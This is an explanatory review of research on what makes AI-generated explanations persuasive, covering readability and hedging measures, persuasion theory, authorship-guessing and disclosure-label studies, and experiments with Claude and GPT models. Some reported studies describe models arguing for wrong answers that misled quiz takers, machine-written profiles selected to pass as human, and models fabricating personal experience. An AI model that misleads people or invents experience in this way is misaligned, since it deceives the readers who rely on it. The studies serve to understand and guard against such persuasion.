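# Tone, grammar and argument in persuasive AI-generated text

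## What persuasive text is, and how its features are measured

Persuasive text is writing intended to change what a reader believes, feels or does. Social scientists have studied it for nearly a century. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next, now produce it too. A model asked whether a headline is true usually gives reasons for its answer, and those reasons work as an argument even if nobody intended to persuade.

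*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion in the usual way, as intentional, free of coercion and carried by symbols, typically language. It sorts the features that make a message persuasive into content, structure and style. Experiments mostly set aside intent and measure how much people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour change after the message, or how much they differ from those of a control group that never saw it.

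### Four outcomes that studies mix

A reader may find a text convincing, trust its author, change a belief because of it, or act on it. Research on AI explanations switches between these four outcomes, often within one paper.

Researchers measure how convincing a text seems by asking readers to rate it, and they measure trust with questionnaires. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, a 2025 paper on explaining optimisation software, used a trust questionnaire with five-point agreement scales, reversed the scores for negatively worded items and summed the answers. The total rose after people saw explanations in any of the three formats. Credibility, meaning how believable or trustworthy a text or its author seems, covers only these two outcomes. Researchers need before-and-after measurements or a control group to show that a belief changed, and a choice somebody made to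 show action.

The outcomes are only loosely correlated. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message and their attitude afterwards. The judgements therefore account for about a sixth of the variation in attitude. People may also judge a message effective because it has already persuaded them. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* fitted statistical models to survey data on fear appeals, and the fit was better when the judgement came first.

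How much people like an explanation can also differ from how much they trust the system behind it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns software agents that plan from beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants did not consistently prefer explanations that contrasted the agent's action with an alternative, but those explanations produced more trust than full ones did. Full explanations produced less trust than no explanation.

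Following advice more often also doesn't necessarily make people's judgements more accurate. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people make 20 judgements each, such as whether a student would pass a class, while seeing a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o (they generated the material in March 2025). Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extravagantly persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not differ reliably between the conditions (p = 0.44). An exploratory breakdown suggests this was because much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions.

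### One claim, four versions

Three features of the text itself matter here. Tone is the attitude the text conveys, such as confident, hesitant, neutral, warm or flattering. Grammatical structure is the length, complexity and correctness of the sentences, and whether they use the first person. Argumentative sophistication is how developed the reasoning appears, including its reasons, evidence, examples and replies to objections. The word "appears" is needed because a false explanation can look as developed as a true one.

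Take the claim that bread goes stale faster in the fridge.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The starch in it hardens as it cools. It hardens fastest just above freezing. |
| Confident tone | Bread definitely goes stale faster in the fridge. The starch in it always hardens as it cools. It clearly hardens fastest just above freezing. |
| One long sentence | Because the starch in bread hardens as it cools, and hardens fastest just above freezing, bread goes stale faster in the fridge. |
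| Fuller argument | The plain version, plus: A sealed bag does not stop this, since the loaf need not dry out to go stale. The fridge does slow mould, so a loaf that must last a week is an exception. |

Each rewrite is meant to change one feature but also changes others. The word "always" makes the claim stronger than it was in the plain text, so the content changes along with the tone. The long sentence needs a "because", which marks the reason explicitly and makes the argument easier to see. The fuller argument has 54 words, compared with 21 in the plain text, and roughly twice as many checkable claims. The number of checkable claims is its information density, which the large persuasion experiments examine as a cause in its own right. The fuller argument also sounds more modest because it includes an exception.

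Researchers also struggle to vary a text's persuasiveness without changing its other features. Marusich and colleagues kept word counts and reading levels fairly close across their three styles, but their most persuasive versions also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the comparison did not isolate persuasiveness. They cite earlier work in which asking a model for a different persuasive style substantially changed the length of its output, and limiting the length could make the output less persuasive.

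### Counting the features

Grammar is the easiest to put a number on. The Flesch reading-ease score uses two averages:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher means easier. The plain bread passage has 21 words, 3 sentences and 27 syllables, which gives 7 words per sentence and 1.286 syllables per word:

206.835 − 7.105 − 108.771 = 91.0

The one-sentence version has 22 words and 29 syllables, so 22 words per sentence and 1.318 syllables per word:

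206.835 − 22.330 − 111.518 = 73.0

Joining the sentences lowers the readability score by 18 points. Vocabulary can lower it nearly as much. Replacing "hardens" with "crystallises" both times in the plain version reduces the score to about 75, even though the sentences stay the same length. The confident version also scores about 75, only because "definitely", "always" and "clearly" are fairly long words. An experimenter who makes a text more confident may therefore make it less readable without noticing. Changing "faster" to "slower" in the first sentence of the plain version makes the claim false but leaves the score at 91.0.

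Many papers report a grade level instead. The Flesch–Kincaid formula converts the same two averages into years of schooling, so a higher number means harder text. The Gunning Fog index uses the share of words with three or more syllables. Both can mislead on short technical texts. Marusich and colleagues warn that their grade levels may have been too high because the variable names in their data were long words, which the explanations repeated.

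Researchers measure tone by counting words from a list. A hedge ("perhaps") weakens the stated certainty of a claim, and a booster ("clearly") strengthens it. The confident bread passage has three boosters in 24 words, or 12.5 per hundred, and the plain one has none. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) takes its hedges from a published list and splits the strengthening words into "boosters", which express a high degree ("deeply"), and "maximizers", which sit at the very top of the scale ("completely"). Compared with human persuaders, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used fewer hedges and fewer boosters but more maximizers, a difference that a single count of confident words would have obscured. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that word lists ignore context, which means that "completely" counts as a maximizer even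 in "I am not completely sure".

Argument takes more labour to measure, because annotators must split a text into units, label each one as a claim or a premise (a reason offered for a claim), and mark which units support or attack which. In the plain bread passage, the first sentence is the claim and the other two are premises that support it only when taken together. In the fuller version, the detail about the sealed bag answers an objection the reader might raise, and the remark about mould limits the claim. Two people usually label the same texts separately so that researchers can check how far the labels agree.

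The marking also shows that the plain passage omits two premises: that a fridge runs just above freezing, and that people use "stale" to mean that the starch has hardened. Without them the argument is not logically valid, because a valid argument's conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Readers fill such gaps without effort, which is one reason a count of premises is a poor guide to how good the reasoning is.

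### Why surface features might persuade

Much of this research uses the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. They define elaboration, in a passage quoted by TheorizeIt, as how far a person scrutinises the arguments relevant to an issue. People who scrutinise the arguments take the central route and respond to the quality of the reasons, while those who don't take the peripheral route and respond to cues. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists cues such as apparent expertise and the number of arguments, whatever their quality. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the route a person takes depends on motivation and ability. Attitudes formed by the central route should last longer and predict behaviour better.

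A language model can easily produce expert vocabulary and a long list of reasons. These should sway readers who are tired, hurried or new to the subject, but a motivated expert should be much harder to fool.

One standard test of the theory gives people strong or weak arguments and checks whether those who enjoy thinking, a trait called need for cognition, respond more to the difference. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test in many laboratories, with 2,365 participants according to the summary in FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Strong arguments were clearly more persuasive than weak ones, but the extra response among people who enjoy thinking was not reliably different from zero. Luttrell, Petty and Xu revised the procedure in 2017 and found the extra response.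 *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* then tried the revised procedure on 1,219 people at nine sites and found the effect again, but much smaller (f² = 0.025, a few per cent of the variation).

The finding that better arguments persuade people more on average is dependable. The claim about which readers rely on cues is less certain, and the worry about language models depends on that claim. In an older theoretical objection, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single route to persuasion instead of two. Kerr, Schultz and colleagues, in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, used a replication analysis to question whether the two-route model is still relevant to digital advertising.

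The confidence heuristic, a narrower idea, is people's tendency to take a confident speaker to be more knowledgeable and competent, a result that Liu and colleagues attribute to Price and Stone (2004). This is a sensible rule of thumb between people, as long as those who know more also sound more certain. But a language model's tone need not track its accuracy, since an instruction about style can change its tone without affecting whether it is right. The heuristic therefore predicts that people will believe confident machine text whether it is right or wrong.

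Confidence should also stop persuading readers once they catch the speaker in a false claim. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the benefit of confidence reversed after claims proved false, and their own data look similar. In their experiment, a persuader tried to talk quiz takers into a right or a wrong answer. When quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, later compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. With a human persuader, it barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) reports that falling intonation also helps only under some conditions, and that other signs of vocal confidence, such as very fast speech, can make a message harder to understand.

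Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. According to the theory, readers mistake that ease for a sign that the text is true or its author competent, so a language model's clean, error-free prose should gain credibility before anyone checks a fact. Liu and colleagues' data don't fit the simplest version of this prediction, that easier text persuades more. Quiz takers complied more with Claude than with human persuaders, although Claude's chats were harder to read by one measure, with a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8.2 against 3.5. This doesn't refute the theory, because eighth-grade prose isn't hard for most adults, Claude also wrote about five times as many words, and the grade score only approximates how easy the text felt to read.

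Other results are consistent with an effect of fluency. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports that its full explanations lowered trust and suggests that excessive length or complexity may be the reason. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes a 2016 study by Kizilcec in which explaining how an algorithm graded students tended to raise trust, while showing the detailed calculation lowered it.

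Then there is the photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people at a copying machine in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Some heard an empty reason, that the experimenter had "to make copies". The rest heard a real one, that the experimenter was in a rush. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person waiting, and big if more. These are the shares who agreed:

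| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The popular claim that any "because" will do ignores the bottom row. It also rests on very few people, since 60% is 9 out of 15 people and 93% is 14 out of 15. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled the rows and got 37.5%, 50% and 62.5%, which makes the gain from an empty reason 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Even the contrast between small and big favours, which Langer and colleagues relied on when challenged, is 33 points with a standard error of 19. Gelman argues that data this noisy don't support the claim, but does not call it false.

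*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) challenged Langer's work with four studies in the same style. People complied less when the reason was within the asker's control ("I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("I feel really sick"), so they were evidently listening to the content. Two further studies did not reproduce Langer's original result, but the wording differed from hers and none of the studies was an exact repeat.

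If Langer's idea applies to machine-written text, then at low stakes, anything in the form of an explanation should increase trust, even if it explains nothing. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock nutrition app and three groups of ten people. One group got no explanations, one got empty ones, and one got real ones. An empty explanation might say that the app needed users' details because the algorithm needed them. Median trust ratings were mostly higher with either kind of explanation than with none. When the app recommended a salad for a person who disliked salad, nobody chose it without an explanation, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues reported their results only descriptively.

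Other experiments found the opposite. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised self-reported trust, and with an accurate classifier they lowered it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that weak explanations made people underestimate how accurate an image classifier was. An empty reason can evidently lower trust as well as raise it. None of these systems was a chatbot writing fluent paragraphs, so it is unclear how far either result applies to chatbots.

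### What each kind of study can show

Interviews and open survey questions record what readers noticed and what they believe moved them. They can reveal features that no experimenter thought to vary, but they are poor evidence of causes. If Langer was right even about small favours, the people at the copier could not have named what swayed them. People are not much better at judging what persuades others. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a survey experiment that measured the effects of political messages on 23,167 people. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects, and both groups did little better than guessing.

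Comparing texts shows which features correlate with successful persuasion, not whether they cause it. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned quiz takers to a human persuader or to Claude, so the difference in compliance (59.9% with humans, 67.5% with Claude) is an effect of the persuader. But they did not randomly assign the wording. To test whether wording explained the difference, they ran a mediation analysis, which multiplied Claude's increase in the density of maximizers (0.15) by the rise in compliance associated with each unit of density (10.4 points). The result suggests that about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage came from maximizers. The second estimate is a correlation, though, so maximizers may just accompany some other habit of Claude's prose that affects compliance. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

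A randomised experiment on the wording itself closes that gap by randomly assigning readers to the confident or the plain version. The two groups then differ on average only in what they read, so a reliable difference in belief must come from the text. The difference may still come from a feature of the text other than the one being studied, as the bread passages show, and the result may not hold for other readers, topics or models.

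The difference is probably small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed meta-analyses of choices about how to write a message, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 people by Utrecht University's count. The median effect was a correlation of about 0.10, roughly the difference between persuading 55 readers in a hundred and 45. The range of effects expected in a new study usually included some in the opposite direction, even when O'Keefe and Hoeken narrowed the conditions. An experiment with two versions of a text needs close to 800 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but Langer had 120 and Eiband had 30.

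## What readers say makes an explanation convincing

A group from the University of Toronto and NAVER AI Lab interviewed 20 people about short explanations of possible sexism, some written by people and some by a language model. They chose subtle sexism because judging it depends partly on the reader's values, so there is no agreed answer to check an explanation against.

*The Explanation That Hits Home* (2024) sorts the features that affected these readers into four groups: tone, grammatical elements, argumentative sophistication and relation to the user. The first three are in the text itself, but relation to the user depends on who is reading, since the same explanation can match one person's opinions and contradict another's. The features also affected readers differently depending on whether they thought a person or a machine had written the explanation.

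### The eight cases

*Just Like Me* (Ferguson, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2024), a companion workshop paper, describes how the interview cases were chosen. The researchers collected 117 incidents from Reddit, Twitter and the Everyday Sexism Project, each with somebody's explanation of why it was or wasn't sexist. They then gave each incident three times to GPT-3, a state-of-the-art OpenAI model at the time, producing 351 more explanations. From this material they picked eight cases for the interviews, with coherent explanations under five sentences long.

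| Case | Author | Gist of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People act surprised that a girl is studying advanced science | Person | No offence meant, but it comes when children are choosing careers and can put girls off |
| A man at work calls an adult woman a girl | Person | Maddening, and nobody should do the same to a man |
| The single word "hysterical" | Person | It comes from the Greek for uterus, and people rarely use it of men |
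| A father expects housework from his daughter but not his sons | Person | Chores shouldn't depend on gender, and the writer enjoyed yard work growing up |
| Men put women's behaviour down to biology | GPT-3 | Sexist and insulting, because it reduces women to their bodies |
| Novels treat courage or a firm grip as unwomanly | GPT-3 | Sexist, because it admires a woman for not acting like one |
| "Guys" for a mixed group | GPT-3 | Not sexist, because the word isn't gendered |
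| "Dear" or "girls" as friendly names for women | GPT-3 | Unsure, since the kindness has condescending undertones |

Participants imagined that they had to decide whether each case was sexist, with advice from someone who might be a person or a machine. They guessed which it was, rated the explanation for relevance, convincingness and trustworthiness, and gave their reasons. Ten were women, nine were men and one was non-binary, and their average age was 30. Some read the explanations and others heard them.

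The eight texts made the comparison between people and GPT-3 unfair. The human explanations were among the better ones in the collection, and all four criticised the behaviour they described. GPT-3 wrote the only explanation that denied any sexism and the only undecided one. A reader who seemed to prefer human explanations might just have preferred their verdicts. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that most people who post about subtle sexism do so to complain about it.

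The answers also differ in several features at once. GPT-3's answer about "guys" has 16 words in three sentences, offers one reason and then repeats its verdict. Its answer about "dear" has 60 words in three sentences, uses "I" and hedges. If readers rated one answer higher, the cause could be its tone, sentence length, reasoning or verdict.

### Personal experience, and agreement

Seventeen of the 20 participants remarked on personal experience in the explanations, for a total of 56 remarks. Participants remarked on personal opinion 20 times. They mentioned both mainly when they believed a person had written the explanation, and often gave them as reasons for that belief. One participant reasoned that the specific examples had to come from someone with "real-world experience". Another took the story about household chores as proof of a human author, partly because the thought of an AI writing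 it was "a bit unnerving".

Participants generally found explanations more convincing and trustworthy when they drew on experience, though many wanted more than that. One dismissed an explanation as "just an opinion" because it gave no sources. Another trusted an explanation because it seemed to draw on both academic knowledge and first-hand experience. The general preference for experience fits a political study by Kubin and colleagues, cited by Ferguson and colleagues, in which personal experiences of harm convinced people more than facts did.

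Most often, though, participants compared the explanation with their own opinions and experience. The interviewers never asked for participants' own views of the cases, but 19 of the 20 volunteered them. Across 160 judgements (20 people judging eight explanations each), participants compared the explanation with their own opinion 97 times and with their own experience another 48 times, so this was a normal way of answering. These counts measure how often people mentioned something, not how much it affected their ratings.

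Participants tended to find an explanation more convincing and more trustworthy when it matched their own opinion. "It's just in line with my personal values system", one said. Another trusted an explanation a lot, but thought someone who disagreed with it might give it only a three. A third disagreed with an explanation and felt unable to say whether it was convincing.

Ferguson and colleagues call this confirmation bias: seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. That seems right for the participant who cited a values system, but some of the agreement was more sensible. According to the explanation of "hysterical", people rarely use the word to describe men. A reader who has noticed the same thing has independent evidence for the claim, and would reasonably find the explanation more convincing. The interviews don't separate these two kinds of agreement,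 so they can't show how much of the effect is bias.

In either case, a high rating here is weak evidence of persuasion. People who find an explanation convincing because they already agreed with it haven't changed their minds. The researchers hoped GPT-3 would offer new perspectives, but users may rate highest the explanations that add least to what they already think. Ferguson and colleagues suggest showing several explanations with different views side by side.

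Ferguson and colleagues also worry about invented experience. One participant said they would give a woman speaking from "lived experience" a four or a five for convincingness, and suggested that the experience would have to be real. A language model can write about a childhood it never had, and a reader who believes the story will give it weight it doesn't deserve. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that designers must disclose AI authorship even if this reduces trust. However, none of the four GPT-3 explanations recounts an event. The interviews show how people treat stories they believe to be real, but don't show how they would react if they learned that a model had made one up.

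GPT-3 is also very old by now, and its successors differ in more than fluency. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025) compares human answers on subtle sexism with those of several models. In one example, people explain a woman's bad mood by saying she must be on her period. GPT-3's answer described this as a "common and acceptable explanation of female behavior", while GPT-3.5's described it as a harmful stereotype. GPT-3's answers were also inconsistent, since the one in the biology case from the interviews condemned much the same remark. If agreement drives ratings as strongly as the interviews suggest, many readers would find the newer model's answer more convincing for its verdict alone, regardless of its prose.

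### Guessing the author

In the interviews, participants used agreement as a clue to who had written a text. One said, "This feels like a response that I would have, personally", and therefore guessed that a human had written it. Participants compared a text's opinions with their own overwhelmingly when they thought the author was human, but GPT-3 had often written the text. So readers who agree with a model's text may think a person wrote it, and then give it the extra weight they give to a person's experience.

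In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) tested such guesses on a much larger scale. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether a person or a model had written profiles like those on Airbnb, a dating site and a freelance marketplace. The models were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the researchers had trained further on real profiles. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't help, nor did telling people after each answer whether they were right.

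People agreed on whether a person or an AI had written a text slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which means that they shared some wrong ideas. When asked to explain a judgement, 40% mentioned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. They took family stories, first-person pronouns and warmth as signs of a person, and a monotonous style as a sign of a machine. Some attributed grammatical errors to a poor AI, and others to a fallible human.

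Jakesch and colleagues didn't rely on these explanations, since people's reports of their own thinking can mislead. They measured features of the profiles and fitted two statistical models, one predicting what readers guessed and the other predicting who had really written the profile. This is how several features changed the odds in each:

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers guessed AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
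|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% |
| Repetition | +8.3% | +47.0% |
| Grammatical problems | +4.8% | −14.9% |
| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% |
| Rare word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% |

Nonsense and repetition helped distinguish AI-generated from human text, but readers gave them too little weight. Readers also mistook grammatical problems, long words and rare word pairs for signs of the wrong source. First-person writing and family topics led them to guess a human author, but neither was significantly associated with either source. Participants in the sexism interviews relied on similar cues when they said that a personal story had to come from a person.

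The researchers had a separate group of 1,300 people mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A rule that called a profile machine-written if at least a third of the people who assessed it found it nonsensical or repetitive was right only 58.8% of the time. That was still more accurate than asking people directly whether a profile was machine-written.

Readers' predictable mistakes can also be exploited. Jakesch and colleagues used the earlier guesses to train programs that predicted which profiles would seem human, then used these programs to pick the top-scoring fifth of a new machine-written batch. New readers took these profiles for human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. The researchers had selected for what readers expect of a human, without improving the language models.

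This evidence comes from profiles, not explanations, and the right-hand column of the table describes GPT-2 and GPT-3, not the models people use now. Better models probably produce less nonsense, which would remove one of the few clues that worked. People's confidence in explaining how they recognise a human author is no evidence that they can do it, and that result should last longer.

### Telling readers that AI was involved

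With a label, readers don't have to guess whether AI wrote a text, though the label may be wrong. In most of the experiments here, labels somewhat reduced readers' trust in the author.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts and rate the supposed author. GPT-4o had generated all 18 texts in full, with translation and light human correction. They ranged from a campaign speech to an encyclopedia entry and a letter to a friend in hospital. After the first ratings, the researchers told readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They highlighted randomly chosen sentences as the supposed AI contribution and asked for the ratings again.

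Ratings of the author fell further as the stated percentage of AI involvement rose, on all five measures: trustworthiness, caring, competence, likability and whether the reader would want further contact. Trust fell most for letters and other personal messages. One reader said that using AI for an apology, "even just a little", put its sincerity in doubt. Readers who knew more about AI lowered their ratings less. The percentage, the type of text and the reader's knowledge of AI together explained only about a fifth of the variation in how ratings changed.

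The loss of trust was about the same for text meant to convince as for plain description. Using AI also lowered the perceived competence of people writing to convince, though Nakano and colleagues describe it as "boosted". In their model, perceived competence fell by 3.9 points for descriptive texts, added up over six ratings. The drop was 1.5 points smaller for texts meant to convince, which still leaves a drop of 2.4.

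A weakness of this design is that asking people the same questions before and after a revelation encourages them to change their answers. Readers told that the share was 0% serve as a partial check, and some of them raised their ratings. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins avoided the problem in a preregistered experiment with 547 people by assigning different readers to different kinds of author. They also found what they call a clear "AI penalty", both for messages written with AI assistance and for those written wholly by AI.

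Most of the earlier experiments that Nakano and colleagues review had similar results. In one, readers rated an essay's quality lower when told that AI had helped write it. In another, by Schilke and Reimann, trust fell less among people who viewed AI favourably. But in other studies in the review, readers rated AI-generated content as equal to or better than human work, especially when they valued efficiency and accuracy.

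*Voices of Authority?!* (Hebbel-Seeger, 2026) offers more direct counterevidence. In its experiment, two groups totalling 60 people heard the same AI-generated educational podcast but were told different things about its origin. Those who knew it was AI-generated reported *less* need to check its facts. This is weak evidence because the sample was small, and feeling less need to check can reflect indifference as well as trust. If the result holds up, labels meant to make people more cautious could make them less so.

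The results may conflict because a label means different things on different texts. On an apology or a letter to a friend, it reveals that somebody didn't make the effort they appeared to make, and 103 of the comments in Nakano's experiment complained of this. An educational podcast doesn't imply that kind of effort, and neither does a chatbot's explanation, because the reader usually knows from the start that a machine wrote it. The penalty on human authors may therefore be weak evidence of how a label affects trust in a chatbot.

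The ratings don't establish whether labels reduce persuasion. Nakano showed readers a campaign speech and a persuasive comment on a news article, but asked them about the author, not the issue. Hebbel-Seeger measured credibility, trust and listeners' evaluation of the content. Readers can think less of someone for using AI and still accept the argument, particularly if it contains facts new to them.

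### Reasons that can't be right

Nakano's experiment also shows that people's explanations of their own reactions can be unreliable. In 132 of 929 usable comments on why ratings had changed or stayed the same, readers complained that the writing was mechanical or unnatural. But the highlighted sentences were chosen at random from text written entirely by a machine, so on average they were no more mechanical than the rest. The readers had also read and rated the whole text before they learned anything about AI.

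One reader liked how the AI's editing had shortened the sentences, though no such editing had happened. Another thought a story would have been shallow without the parts that AI had added. A third, told that a report contained no AI writing, found its author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere", although GPT-4o had written it.

These people weren't necessarily lying or careless. When asked to explain their reaction, they looked for something in the text that would make sense of it, and the label guided their search. Participants in the sexism interviews had no label, but they had given their own guess about the author before rating the explanation. When one of them says that an explanation was trustworthy because it came from experience, they may have found it trustworthy first and then inferred that it came from experience.

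People's writing may reveal influence that their stated reasons miss. In a 2023 study, two members of the Toronto group examined how AI explanations affected people answering the same questions about sexism. According to the University of Toronto's *Talking sense into artificial intelligence*, the participants borrowed terms from the AI's text. *Exploring Subjectivity for more Human-Centric Assessment of Social Biases* (2024) adds that the AI's assessment could affect people's positions as well as their wording. Researchers can count borrowed words without asking people what they found convincing, but the words don't prove a changed belief, since people also copy phrases to save effort.

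## How machine-written arguments differ from human ones

Researchers can measure the texts themselves instead of relying on readers' accounts. They collect arguments by people and by models on the same subjects, score each text and compare the averages. If they also know how much each set of arguments changed readers' minds, they can ask which differences might have mattered.

### Harder to read, and just as persuasive

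*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) used data from an earlier experiment by Anthropic. In that experiment, people rated their agreement with one of 56 claims, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated their agreement again. Claude 3 Opus persuaded them about as well as human writers did. Carrasco-Farré used 1,251 of the responses: 672 to Claude's arguments, 522 to human ones and 57 from a control group.

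He measured grammar with the Flesch–Kincaid grade and vocabulary with a score called perplexity. To calculate it, he took each different word's share of the text, p, and added up −p × log₂ p to get the entropy, H. Perplexity is 2 to the power H. A text that used 100 different words equally often would score 100, and using a few of them more than the rest would lower the score. He also counted moral terms, such as those about care, fairness or harm, and scored sentiment by adding points for positive words and subtracting them for negative ones.

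| Average per argument | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 13.26 | 12.16 |
| Perplexity | 111.4 | 102.7 |
| Moral terms | 12.09 | 9.91 |
| Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Claude's arguments and the human ones differed reliably on every measure except sentiment scores. In moral vocabulary, for example, "suffering" appears 111 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in the human ones, while "love" appears 9 times in Claude's and 30 times in the human ones.

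Claude's arguments were harder to read than the human ones but no less persuasive, which is unexpected if easy text persuades best. Carrasco-Farré suggests that readers may take the effort a text demands as a sign of substance, or that the moral language may have made up for the difficulty. The study can't test either idea, because it compares group averages and doesn't check whether the harder arguments persuaded fewer readers than the easier ones. He says he isn't trying to prove a cause. The gap in difficulty is also modest, since three extra words per sentence would produce the same 1.1-grade difference.

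Reading grade also depended on the prompt. Anthropic prompted Claude in four ways, and when the prompt asked it to write as an expert in persuasion, the reading grade of its arguments was indistinguishable from that of the human-written ones.

The sample is probably smaller than it looks. Every word count in the paper is a multiple of three, and 56 claims times four prompts times three readers makes 672, so Carrasco-Farré seems to have counted each text once for every reader. That would make his margins of error too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The differences in grade, perplexity and total moral terms are big enough to still be statistically significant after a correction, but some of the finer differences, such as Claude's extra words about care and sanctity, are not.

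### A quiz with money at stake

An experiment by Liu and colleagues (an earlier version lists Philipp Schoenegger first) measured persuasion by people's answers to a quiz. In the main study, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions about trivia, common illusions and future events. A random 180 worked alone. The rest chatted during each question with a persuader, either a person (354) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (354).

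For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and only they knew which it was. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Paying the human persuaders addresses a weakness of earlier comparisons, in which the people competing with the model often had little reason to try. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

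People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The others did better or worse depending on what their partner argued for:

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than people, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Its lead in compliance, the share of answers that went the persuader's way, was 3.5 percentage points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones. Quiz takers already knew most of the right answers, which left less room to raise their accuracy than to lower it, so the larger lead for wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean Claude was better suited to deception. Even when Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it less than half the time.

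Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point per question, which would leave around four by the tenth. Compliance with human persuaders stayed flat, while compliance with Claude fell, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. On those questions, compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question. When Claude argued for the right answer, it fell by less than half a point per question, which wasn't reliably different from no decline.

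A follow-up study with DeepSeek v3 had weaker results. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders had (34.7% against 28.2%), but the difference wasn't reliable either when they argued for correct answers or overall. The human figures came from the first study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a human or to DeepSeek.

In the chats, Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, DeepSeek 51 and people 14. Claude's sentences were twice as long as people's (10.9 words against 5.4), and 26% of its words counted as difficult, compared with 18% of people's. Claude also sounded more certain, since it used fewer hedges and more maximizers. Liu and colleagues suggest that this longer, more complex style may have signalled expertise. But people wrote such short chat messages that almost any full explanation would look sophisticated next to them.

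### Which difference did the persuading?

A feature that separates the winning texts from the losing ones may have had nothing to do with the result. Take three invented texts, where the last column is how far each one moved its readers on a 100-point scale:

| Text | Words | Reading grade | Facts | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 8 | 4 | 4 points |
| B | 200 | 10 | 8 | 6 points |
| C | 300 | 12 | 12 | 8 points |

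You could conclude that every extra 100 words adds two points, that every extra grade adds one point, or that every extra fact adds half a point. All of these rules fit the data perfectly, and so do countless mixtures of them. Collecting a thousand more texts wouldn't help if length, difficulty and facts kept rising together.

A text with 200 words, 12 facts and a reading grade of 8 would help because it breaks the pattern. The length rule predicts a shift of 6 points for it, the grade rule predicts 4, and the fact rule predicts 8. Testing these predictions requires writing the text and showing it to randomly chosen readers, as experiments that vary one feature do.

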